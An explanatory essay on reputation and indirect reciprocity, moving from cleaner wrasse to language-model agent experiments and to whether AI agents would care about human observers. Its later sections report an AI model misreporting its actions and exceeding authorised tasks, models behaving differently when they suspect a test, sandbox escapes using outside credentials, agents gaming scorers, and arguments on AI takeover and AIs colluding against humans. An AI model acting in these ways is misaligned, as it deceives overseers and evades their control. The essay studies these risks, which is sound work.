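Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off the skin of other fish, known as clients. They treat clients differently depending on who else is nearby, though they probably have no concept of reputation. Cleaners would rather eat a client's protective mucus than its parasites, which puts them in conflict with their clients. Most clients cannot cheat the cleaner in return, so how the cleaner treats them depends on what else they can do.

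Predatory clients, which could eat the cleaner, hardly ever jolt as if bitten. Harmless clients jolt two to six times per 100 seconds. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* describes how these harmless clients respond. Visitors, which can reach several cleaning stations, typically swim off when bitten. Residents have only one station and usually chase the cleaner, which makes it more cooperative towards them next time. Both kinds of client therefore have some power over the cleaner, though a resident has to spend energy on the chase and then return to the same fish.

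Other fish often watch cleaners at work. Clients avoid a cleaner they have just seen bite another client, and cleaners behave better when watched. A cleaner may therefore treat a small client well because a larger one is waiting nearby.

Some cleaners take advantage of this, as the biologist Redouan Bshary showed in *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish* (2002). These "biting cleaners" mainly cheat large, harmless clients, especially visitors. Clients that have seen a bite tend to keep away, so the cleaner strokes small residents with its fins, which lowers their stress. When larger fish see this and come over to be cleaned, the cleaner bites them. According to *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, most biting cleaners are females, and they usually do this in the spawning season, when they need more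 energy.

Bshary argued that anyone who relies on image scores can be tricked this way when some encounters matter more than others. A cheat can earn a good score where helping takes little effort, then exploit it where cheating is profitable. Dave could do the same by giving up 1 to bring Carol soup in front of Alice, then gaining 8 at the cider press before Alice threw him out. If he had needed to do a day's work on Carol's roof instead, he would have stayed away, because he would have been giving up 10 to gain 8.

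The small resident benefits from the deception because it gets a massage from a cleaner that is otherwise unusually inclined to cheat, while the larger client gets bitten. But if larger clients learned to ignore how cleaners treat small ones, a biting cleaner would gain nothing from giving the massage.

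## Experiments with reputation among language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text, and a language-model agent is one that chooses actions in a task or game. Researchers have tested these agents in many of the games that economists use in experiments with students. The agents often respond strongly to reputation. But in most of these experiments the recipient later takes a turn as helper, so the results apply to people like Alice and Bob. A few studies include a recipient who, like Carol, can do nothing, but none seems to have combined such a recipient with observers whose leverage varies.

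### Agents that gossip about one another

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, used a system they call ALIGN to test eight models in a donation game with and without gossip. The program paired agents at random and never paired the same two twice, so recipients couldn't repay or punish a helper themselves. After each round, helpers became recipients and recipients became helpers, so each recipient would soon decide whether to help someone else. Only the two agents in a pair saw what the helper did, but in the gossip version the recipient then sent everyone a message about it, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

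The instructions told every agent that it was self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The table shows how often agents helped when the instructions also said that the game would go on indefinitely. Each figure is an average over five runs, in which each agent had four turns as helper.

| Model | Type | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% |
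| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not reasoning | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | Reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | Reasoning | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 0% | 69% |

Gossip made every model more helpful, as theory predicts for selfish agents. Suppose everyone helps recipients with no reported refusals and refuses the rest. An agent that always helps pays *c* in one round and receives *b* in the next. If a payoff in the next round is worth *γ* times as much as one now, its total is

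−*c* + *γb* − *γ*²*c* + … = (*γb* − *c*)/(1 − *γ*²).

An agent that refuses to help gets nothing from then on, so helping is at least as good as refusing when *γ* ≥ *c*/*b*. Zhu and colleagues normally set *γ* at 0.99. Lowering *γ* reduces what observers can do to an agent later. It generally made agents help less, and the reasoning models responded most.

In another version, the agents knew how many rounds there would be. A known last round removes a selfish agent's reason to help in any round. The reasoning models mostly refused to help, even though every recipient published a report, while some chat models kept helping. Helpers were in a similar position to Bob on his night shift. The reasoning models behaved as the objection about powerless observers predicts, but they had been instructed to be selfish.

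Zhu and colleagues also added a "greedy" agent that never helped and never sent a message. The others helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. Carol would look the same to them if she could neither help nor speak, so this is probably the best available evidence of how such agents would treat her, and it suggests they would help her less over time.

Messages can include an explanation, so they might allow the agents to excuse Carol. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with ratings of 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been given a shared meaning for the numbers, and even then several models did worse than with messages. But someone would have to offer the excuse, and the others would have to accept it. The strategy in the paper's proof doesn't allow for excuses, so Carol's first failure to help would end all help to her, and the refusals would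 then spread to others, as they do under image scoring.

### The other player's reputation and the agent's own

An agent may use others' reputations to decide whom to help without caring about its own. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured the two tendencies separately in five small open-weight models. Three were reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo-3-7B-Think), and two were ordinary instruction-following models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B).

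The game was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. The agent saw its opponent's image score, between −5 and +5, and a short history consistent with that score. In half of the trials, the agent was told in its instructions that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous and would leave no record.

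Across 1,000 trials per type of model, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, compared with 37 points for the other models. Making the agent's own choice public raised cooperation by only 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. Students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's Zurich experiment helped 37 points more often when their own record was visible, though they were playing a different game for real money.

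These agents' choices depended a good deal on whom they were dealing with and only a little on how the choices would look to others. This is bad for Carol, because such an agent would refuse her over her score, and being watched would do little to stop it.

The opponents in SODE were not powerless, because each could refuse to cooperate in the same round. They didn't need to report anything, since the record was automatic. The observers were future opponents, so the public condition combined being seen with depending on the observers later. However, the opponents had this power only in the instructions, because each trial ended after one decision and Jung and colleagues had fixed the opponents' scores in advance.

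Oddly, when their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes cooperated less with the most trustworthy opponents, who scored +5, than with those who scored +4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting opponents who were almost certain to cooperate. If so, an excellent reputation could make a defenceless person more likely to be exploited when nobody is watching.

### Successive generations of agents

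The earliest well-known experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), tested whether agents would develop cooperation over time. Agents played a donation game over ten generations, with information about others' recent behavior. The half with the highest payoffs survived each generation. New agents replaced the rest and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Vallinder and Hughes saw this as a simplified picture of companies releasing new versions of their models.

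Cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those using Gemini 1.5 Flash. Results also differed between runs of the same model. Every recipient was a helper at other times. An agent that could never give would have kept all its own resources, so it might have been among the survivors, at least until the others stopped giving to it.

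Later work raises two doubts about what the rise in cooperation means. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that new agents might tend to write more generous strategies than the ones they learned from. Cooperation would then rise even if survival had nothing to do with payoffs. A control group with random survival would reveal this, and the market experiment includes one. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed end, so purely selfish agents should never have cooperated in it. The Claude agents may therefore have succeeded more because they were disposed to cooperate than because they calculated the effects on their reputation.

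Newer models do not always cooperate. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games about shared resources. Simulated users copied whichever setups earned the most. Over 100 runs, large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two of them. Everyone who benefited in these games could also contribute or hold back. If copying the highest earners drives out generosity even under those conditions, it is unlikely to preserve generosity to someone who can never contribute.

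### Recipients who can do nothing

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the dictator game. They asked each model to divide a sum, usually $10, with another participant, who couldn't reject the offer, repay it or tell anyone about it. There were no observers. They worded the request in ten neutral ways and repeated each wording ten times, giving up to 100 answers per model in each condition.

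Most models usually split the money equally. People give away about 28% on average, according to a review that Einwiller and colleagues cite. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away more than half, while Qwen was more likely to keep the money. A self-interested agent would have kept everything, because the recipient had no power and nobody else would find out.

This generosity depended on details that shouldn't matter. Longer system prompts, such as the one DeepSeek gives its own chatbot, made several models more generous. Gemini gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that prompts evoking sadness increased giving in reasoning models, again to a recipient who could not reject the offer or punish the giver. Carol would do well with many of these models, but depending on them would be risky.

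*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,017 people and 4,068 language-model agents as observers of a game in which one player divided 30 points with a receiver who could do nothing. Each observer had 10 points and could then give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The agents used GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

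The agents punished more often than the people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing cost more. The agents punished heavily as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, and the cost mattered less to them. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. Asking agents to rate their emotions first made most of them punish more.

If Carol's neighbours were like this, anyone who took even slightly more than a fair share from her would lose everything. But Liu and colleagues measured only the observers, so their experiment doesn't show whether a language-model agent dividing the points would treat the receiver better because such observers were watching.

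Observers can also protect or harm Carol through their opinions. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing another person, and asked whether the potential helper was good or bad. The descriptions included the model's supposed earlier opinion of the recipient. The recipients were fictional, so they could not respond.

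Nearly all of the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They disagreed about bad recipients, but most approved of helping them, which would protect Bob's reputation if he helped Carol after she had acquired a bad label. Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging and would have condemned him. Almost every model's judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background suggested by the characters' names, though less than they varied with the situation.

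Pires and colleagues could shift these judgements with extra instructions. When they asked four models to judge so as to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which gives Bob a good reputation if he helps Carol but gives Carol a bad one because she can't help anyone. The descriptions didn't vary whether a person was able to help, so the results don't show whether the models would excuse Carol if they knew she couldn't.

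### Mathematical models of mixed populations

A separate line of research uses equations to model how artificial agents would affect cooperation among people, without language models or human participants. The simulated people copy strategies that earn more, while the artificial agents follow a fixed rule. Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, acknowledges that these models are not connected to recent language models.

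*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) starts with a simulated population of 100 in which everyone knows everyone's reputation and help gives the recipient twice what the helper gives up. Cooperation was rare without artificial agents, but making four members artificial discriminators raised it considerably under image scoring, Stern Judging and a simple form of standing. Artificial agents that helped everyone had almost no effect on the simulated people, who exploited them. A few that never helped anyone destroyed cooperation, even when help was very valuable.

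An agent that never helps behaves as Carol does, so this last result seems to conflict with Lotem and colleagues' finding that a minority who cannot help makes cooperation more stable. One possible explanation is that people in the 2024 model could save money by copying the artificial agents' refusals, while nobody can save money by copying Carol's illness. But this may not be the whole explanation, because an artificial agent that always refused also reduced cooperation in most cases in a later model that ruled out copying.

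In that later model, from *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025), people form private opinions and often disagree about who deserves help. They all deal with the same artificial agent some of the time, and they judge it only by whether it helps. Without the artificial agent, cooperation was close to zero under most norms. It became almost universal when people dealt often enough with an agent that discriminated.

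Most of the simulated people then helped everyone and left it to the machine to refuse defectors. Everyone in the model is able to help, but we can imagine Carol among them. Most of her human neighbours would help her whatever her reputation, while the machine would refuse her. She would be better off than she is among human discriminators, unless she needed something that only the machine could provide.

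### Why the results are hard to interpret

The text used to train language models includes a good deal about the famous games in these experiments. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested whether models recognize a published experiment on financial bubbles. Given the experiment's instructions, o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 correctly named the paper and its authors. They also stated its main findings correctly, though not on every attempt, but they put the bubble's peak at about 100 to 300 when it was near 1,000. A model may therefore recall how an experiment is supposed to turn out without recalling the data.

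*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that conventions which seem to emerge among agents could equally come from their training text. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model can recognise a game and still play it as the instructions describe, and that models often behave differently from the people in published experiments. Both arguments seem right, but neither settles whether a particular result came from training text. For example, ALIGN's reasoning models never helped without gossip, which is the textbook answer, and they could have either worked it out or remembered it.

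Another problem is that ALIGN instructed agents to care only about their own payoff. One version of the instructions added that "Other agents' welfare carries no intrinsic weight". ALIGN also told helpers that the recipient's message would stay on record for all future agents to see. The experiment therefore shows that models can work out when a good reputation serves a selfish goal, but not that they have such a goal when nobody gives them one.

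Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on a model's behavior. In a repeated game in SODE, Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round might not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of instructions for the dictator game that differ only in calling the model "generous" or "selfish". If one word can change how much a model gives, the experimenter's wording partly determines the result.

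Companies also train models to be helpful and fair, and the resulting behavior can look like concern for reputation. GPT-4o Mini helped 99% of the time with gossip and 36% of the time without it, so gossip can account for at most 63 percentage points. Even that increase may not show concern for reputation, since talk of praise and criticism may simply signal that helping is the right thing to do. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that equal splits in the dictator game may reflect training, a lack of self-interest, or a habit of treating fairness as the safe answer. The last two are plausible because a model can't spend the $10.

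Refusals are ambiguous too, because an agent that ignores Carol may be careless or confused. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents requested information from one another to complete tasks and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Senders neither gained nor lost anything by sharing information. Agents who received it also held information that others needed, so they could help or refuse in turn. Some models achieved about 80% of the best possible result and others less than 20%. Part of the shortfall came from agents that withheld or delayed information, although they had no selfish reason to do so.

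### A test with a recipient who can never act

A better test would keep the donation game the same and vary only the recipient's power and the observers' power over the agent. In one version, the recipient later becomes a helper, as in ALIGN. In the other, it never makes a decision or sends a message, and the agents know this. Each version would have three conditions: no observers, observers who learn what the agent did but can never affect the agent, and observers who later decide whether to help it.

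With the powerless recipient, the three motives that are hardest to tell apart predict different results.

| What moves the agent | Nobody learns of the act | Observers without leverage learn of it | Observers with leverage learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Refuses | Refuses | Helps if the leverage is large enough |
| How it looks to anyone | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| Kindness learned in training | Helps | Helps | Helps |

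Experiments should also test several levels of leverage, meaning how much of an agent's payoff the observers control. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by helping, and observers learn of half of all acts and always respond to what they learn. A self-interested agent should start helping when observers control more than 2 points of its payoff. If that threshold is the same whether or not the recipient is powerless, the recipient's lack of power doesn't affect the agent's decision. If the threshold is higher for powerless recipients, the agent may doubt that observers care about them.

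That doubt might be justified, so the observers should also be language-model agents. The experimenter could tell half of them that the recipient is unable to help and let the other half assume that it refuses. Comparing the two groups would show whether agents excuse inability without being instructed to, and whether they reward Bob for helping someone who will never help them.

The instructions should describe an unfamiliar situation and avoid the language of game theory. Some should give the agent no goal and others a selfish one, to separate what a model does by default from what it does on request. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as SODE's 12 percentage points, say between 50% and 62%, requires about 265 independent decisions per condition at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating one prompt 265 times wouldn't be enough, because the answer might depend on a detail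 of that prompt, such as "BTC".

Many models would probably help the powerless recipient in every condition if they had to give up only 1 point, so the experimenter would have to raise that amount until they stopped helping in private. Adding observers without leverage would then show whether being seen changes the models' behavior, and giving the observers leverage would show how much more the models will give up when their own payoff is at stake.

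## Whether AI agents would care what human observers think

Humans currently have a lot of power over AI agents. They train the models, choose which versions to release, decide what tasks to give them and withdraw those that disappoint. Customers can stop paying, and governments can sue. Bob got up at night when the owner of the home was likely enough to dismiss him, and a self-interested AI agent would have a similar reason to behave well while humans hold this power. But much of the power is over the companies that make the agents, and some of it may not last.

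### Leverage over developers and over agents

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Astra behaved more deceptively in these tests than its predecessor had. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

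OpenAI was under other pressure too. In August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which scores a model's actions and makes high-scoring ones more likely, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and wanted a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

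OpenAI lost a product launch because of the bad test results, but it is harder to say what Astra lost. Suppose the owner of Carol's home replaces Bob with a robot controlled by an AI agent, and the robot ignores Carol at night. If the owner finds out and cancels the contract, the developer loses its fee. The agent loses something only if it has a goal that the cancellation would block, such as finishing a task or continuing to run. Even then, it will treat Carol better to avoid that loss only if it foresees the cancellation.

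The developer can still pass the pressure on by retraining the agent to respond when Carol calls. This works even if the agent doesn't fear losing anything, because retraining changes how it tends to act. Players in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations didn't need to care about their reputations either, because selection favoured the strategies that earned more. Developers do something similar when they keep some versions of a model and alter others. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI planned to keep Astra's underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

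The developer faces the same calculation as Bob. If fixing the robot's behaviour would cost 500 and each cancelled contract loses the developer 60, at least nine homes must cancel before the repair pays for itself. Carol's opinion affects this calculation only if it reaches an owner who acts on it. People who use and pay for an AI system are in a stronger position than people on whom others use it.

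### Models that suspect a test

If an agent behaves well only because humans have leverage, it should behave worse when it thinks they aren't looking. This is hard to test, because recognising a test means recognising that someone is looking. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model said it suspected it was being tested more often than the company's other recent models did. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company said this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

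Anthropic also looked for unvoiced suspicion of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

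These figures don't show whether suspicion made the model behave better. It might have improved the model's behaviour if the model was trying to pass, or made it careless if the model treated everything in the scenario as unreal. The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic said little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that awareness of testing had increased but had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

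Tests can understate misconduct if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose tests find misconduct in 3% of cases, the model suspects a test in 43% of all cases, and suspicion suppresses misconduct completely. All the misconduct then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is 3/0.57, or about 5.3%. If the model never suspected a test once in use, and the cases were otherwise alike, it would misbehave at that higher rate, nearly twice as often as in the tests.

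The same doubt applies to some encouraging results. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Better training probably explains part of such a large drop, but the newer model's greater suspicion could also have contributed.

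In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed. A model that fully complied would treat Carol the same whether or not anyone was watching, so reputation would no longer affect what it did.

### Attention to a scorer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents in a July 2026 evaluation incident seemed mainly to want to learn how the scoring worked. That is different from caring what humans thought of them.

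Suppose Bob's pay depends on a sensor beside Carol's bed that records each visit. He discovers that waving a towel in the doorway sets it off, and from then on he waves the towel and goes back to bed. Bob pays close attention to how the home assesses him, but he would have gone in if he wanted Carol to think well of him.

Carol is safer with an agent that wants her to approve of what it actually did than with one that only wants her good opinion. A man who only wants Carol to think he came might skip the visit and tell her in the morning that he looked in while she was asleep. Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own actions would be a similar problem if the model gave them to please its users, though they could have other causes.

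An experimenter could separate these motives by having the agent choose between an action that earns a high score but that a human will later discover and dislike, and one that earns a lower score but that the human would approve of. The human's discovery must not affect the score or later training, and the agent must believe this. An agent that takes the high score every time cares about the scorer. Choosing the lower score would be some evidence of concern for the human, although an agent trained to be kind might do so without thinking about anybody's opinion.

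For now, AI agents' attention to scorers fits the objection that reputation constrains behavior only when observers have power over the agent. Scores during training determine how a model changes, so they affect an AI agent more than almost anything an ordinary person could do. An agent could be extremely sensitive to scores and still not care what people with little power over it think.

### How humans could lose their leverage

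Humans could lose their leverage suddenly, if an AI system seized power, or gradually, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on what they call gradual disempowerment. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so these powerful institutions have had a reason to take some notice of what people want. That reason weakens if AI does more and more of the work, even though nobody intends that outcome and each replacement looks sensible when it happens. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from its citizens, who may then find it harder to stop the next replacement.

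This argument makes a strong case about incentives, but it doesn't show how fast the process would go or that people would fail to resist it. People still vote, own property and run the companies, and may resist while they can.

Dan Hendrycks makes a related point about direct reciprocity in his textbook on AI safety (AI Safety Book). As AI agents become more advanced, cooperating with humans may no longer be worthwhile for them. They may prefer to cooperate with one another, because humans can take much longer to return a favour. Suppose an agent gives up 1 to do a favour and later receives 3, but what it receives loses 1% of its value with each round of waiting. If the partner returns the favour in the next round, it is worth 2.97. After 200 rounds, it is worth only about 0.4, less than the agent gave up. The longest worthwhile wait is 109 rounds, which is just under two hours if a round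 lasts a minute.

A more patient agent would mind the delay less, and an agent with spare capacity might do favours for both humans and other agents. The numbers matter most when helping a human means turning down someone faster.

Optimists sometimes reply that trade benefits even very unequal partners, but it may protect the weaker partner only while the stronger one's time is scarce. An agent that earns 100 an hour doing research would gain by paying Bob 10 for an hour's bookkeeping that it could do in ten minutes, because ten minutes of its time is worth about 17. Bob would then have some leverage, since he could refuse to work if the agent mistreated him. But if a second copy of the agent could do the bookkeeping for 50 cents, nobody would pay Bob 10, and he would lose that leverage. Trade could still protect people who own something valuable, provided the agents respect their ownership.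 It would do little for Carol, who has neither work nor property to offer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect highly capable AI to be extremely dangerous. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that humans could use their present leverage to make a deal, letting an AI system grow more powerful if it promises to treat them well later. They argue that once the system is far more capable than any human, nobody can punish it for breaking its promise, so it has no practical reason to keep it.

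They add that the problem would remain even if the system could sincerely bind itself, because humans couldn't tell a sincere system from one that was lying or mistaken about how it would think once it matured. They compare its commitment to a promise made at age four, which few adults feel obliged to keep. The argument is persuasive for a system that cares only about its own goals and will one day be too powerful for anyone to hold to account. It is less persuasive where several AI agents stay powerful enough to hold one another to account, because the others might notice if one of them broke a promise to humans.

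### AI agents that rely on human judgements

A human with no leverage over an AI agent might still influence another agent that has some. Suppose an AI agent called Vega cheats Alice, who can do nothing about it herself. She tells Rigel, another AI agent that is thinking of going into business with Vega.

Rigel faces the same odds Bob did when he was looking for a business partner. It gains 10 from a reliable partner, loses 20 to a cheat, and is equally likely to meet either, so it turns down agents it knows nothing about. But suppose humans speak well of 80% of reliable agents and 30% of cheats. An agent with a good report then has a 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%, chance of being reliable, and Rigel gains about 1.8 on average by dealing with it. Vega now has a selfish reason to treat Alice well, which puts Alice in the position Carol was in when Alice judged Bob by his work on the roof.

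This requires human reports to reach agents with leverage, and those agents must find the reports useful. They might not if they have a better source. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggests that AI agents may be able to read one another's source code and internal states, which would make deception very difficult. If inspection showed that Vega was 99% likely to be reliable, a bad report from Alice would lower the figure only to about 97%, assuming the two sources make independent mistakes, so Rigel would go ahead with the deal.

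Vega could also cheat humans and be perfectly reliable towards other agents. Yudkowsky and Soares describe used-car dealers who know which of their cars work, and buyers who have to estimate the chance that a car does. A dealer might always sell working cars to mechanics, who can check, and broken ones to everybody else. A mechanic who heard a customer who isn't a mechanic complain about this dealer would learn nothing about the car he was being offered.

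They think very capable AI systems could keep agreements among themselves in this way. With colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they studied simple programs that could read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate with each other, even if their code is written in different programming languages. Neither needs a reputation or a second round. But a human can't read an AI agent's code and prove what the agent will do, so an agent could choose to keep agreements only with partners that can.

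Competition between groups could widen the gap. The AI Safety Book mentions that such competition can make members of a group cooperate more with one another, which would be undesirable if AI systems came to favour other AIs over humans. In the worst case, their norms would resemble the intolerant ones that Martinez-Vaquero modelled, and Vega would lose standing by helping Alice.

Rigel might adopt Alice's judgement on principle instead of treating it as evidence. If agents generally refused to deal with anyone who had mistreated a human, no agent would gain by mistreating a human, whatever their inspections showed. But a rule that ignored humans could be just as stable, and the agents' own interests give them no reason to choose the rule that protects humans.

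Humans could try to settle the choice in advance by building an institution. Hendrycks discusses an "AI Leviathan", a system that could enforce rules on other AI systems, as a possible defence against malicious or power-seeking ones. He cautions that its relationship with humanity would have to be symbiotic and transparent, or humans might lose control of it. The enforcer would have leverage over Vega, and Alice could complain to it. But if humans had no leverage over the enforcer, they would depend entirely on its willingness to listen.

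### A rule that protects the weak

A powerful AI agent might expect to be weak one day, because developers replace models quickly and more capable agents could soon surround it. It might therefore support a general rule that the strong must not mistreat the weak. Millidge asks whether AI minds might choose their rules from behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance, but leaves the question open.

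Suppose each strong agent gives up 1 unit per period to protect outdated agents and another 1 to protect humans. An agent has a 25% chance of becoming outdated, and protection would then be worth 20 units to it, so its expected benefit from that protection is 5.

| Rule | What a strong agent gives up | Expected benefit to the agent | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
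| Protects outdated AI agents only | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Protects outdated AI agents and humans | 2 | 5 | 3 |

An AI agent does better under a rule that leaves humans out than under the general rule, because it may become weak but can be almost certain that it will never become human. Eriksson made the same criticism of Vanderschraaf's sharing rule. The agent still prefers the general rule to having no rule, and a defender of the veil of ignorance might consider that enough.

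Humans are also easy to identify because they have bodies, reply slowly and can't show anyone their source code. Sugden's workers might have trouble telling Carol from someone with a long illness, but AI agents would seldom have similar trouble recognizing a human.

The agent might still choose the general rule if it thought a narrower one would put its own protection at risk. Agents that had agreed to exclude humans might next exclude the oldest models, then the ones made by an unpopular company. In this example, dropping humans saves the agent 1, and losing its own protection would take away an expected benefit of 5. It should keep humans in if it thinks dropping them would create more than a 20% chance that it will be excluded later. That chance could be far lower if the line between humans and AI agents seems unlikely to move.

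This is also the main question about the view that shared law will protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether future robots share our laws than about whether they share our values. He compared this to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, but they can live well if their neighbours respect property. If the law that protects human owners also keeps the peace among robots, robots would endanger their own property by taking ours.

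Hanson's analogy is strong. Companies and banks rely on the same courts as pensioners, and a government that seized pensions would frighten investors too. Early AI agents may own property jointly with humans, act on their behalf and sign contracts with both humans and other agents, so it could be hard to strip humans of their rights without also damaging the agents' rights.

But retired people have protections that humans might lack among AI agents. They can vote, many have children who care about them, and workers expect to grow old themselves. History also shows that members of a legal system can uphold one another's rights while betraying outsiders. Yudkowsky and Soares point to European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. The colonists went on enforcing contracts with one another. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some treaties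 held, so betrayal wasn't inevitable, but the breaches evidently didn't bring down the colonists' own property law.

Millidge suggests making humans harder to exclude by improving brain–computer interfaces until people can take part directly in a society of AI agents. If many participants were partly human and partly artificial, a rule against humans would be difficult to write and would harm valuable members. This would help those who joined, but an infant, an animal or a person who refused the implant would be as easy to exclude as before.

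Property law is similarly limited because it protects people who have something. A society that never robbed humans might still let destitute humans starve. Carol would need the rule to include some duty to help, which requires more of the strong than a duty to leave her belongings alone.

### A disposition left by training

AI agents might also keep caring about human opinion after they no longer had a reason to. Some of the students in Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment kept helping when their own records were hidden, and most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested shared money equally with a powerless recipient. Perhaps a model could keep that habit after humans lost the power to retrain it.

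Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI agents would care what human observers think. They think human honour is an evolutionary shortcut. The benefits of a reputation for keeping promises come far in the future, which made it hard for people to evolve to keep only the promises that affected their reputation. A general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep their word even when it does them no good. Gradient descent, the process that adjusts a model during training, works differently from evolution, and they see little reason to expect it to produce the same shortcut. They note that even in humans, this distaste often doesn't extend to cheating strangers and people too weak to object.

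They accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people and that way of talking still controls much of their behaviour. They expect this to break down in a system far more capable than humans. In their view, even a successfully trained taste for keeping deals would attach to something strange, as the human taste for sweet and fatty food attached to ice cream.

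Millidge, who is more hopeful about where values come from, thinks competition itself produced affection, a sense of fairness and anger at cheats, because groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who don't. People then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and charity, which they wrote down and taught to their children. A language model learns from those writings, so it starts with a good grasp of the values developers want it to have. Millidge thinks learning values this way is easier than copying the biological drives behind them. But a model could understand a value without acting on it.

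Millidge also lists conditions under which cooperative values survive. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another, and memories long enough for a reputation to form. They must also be unable to calculate the consequences of every act. People follow rules such as "do not steal" because working out when stealing would benefit them is too difficult. An agent that could always work this out would not need the rule, and Millidge thinks its cooperation would then consist of endlessly calculating the best time to defect.

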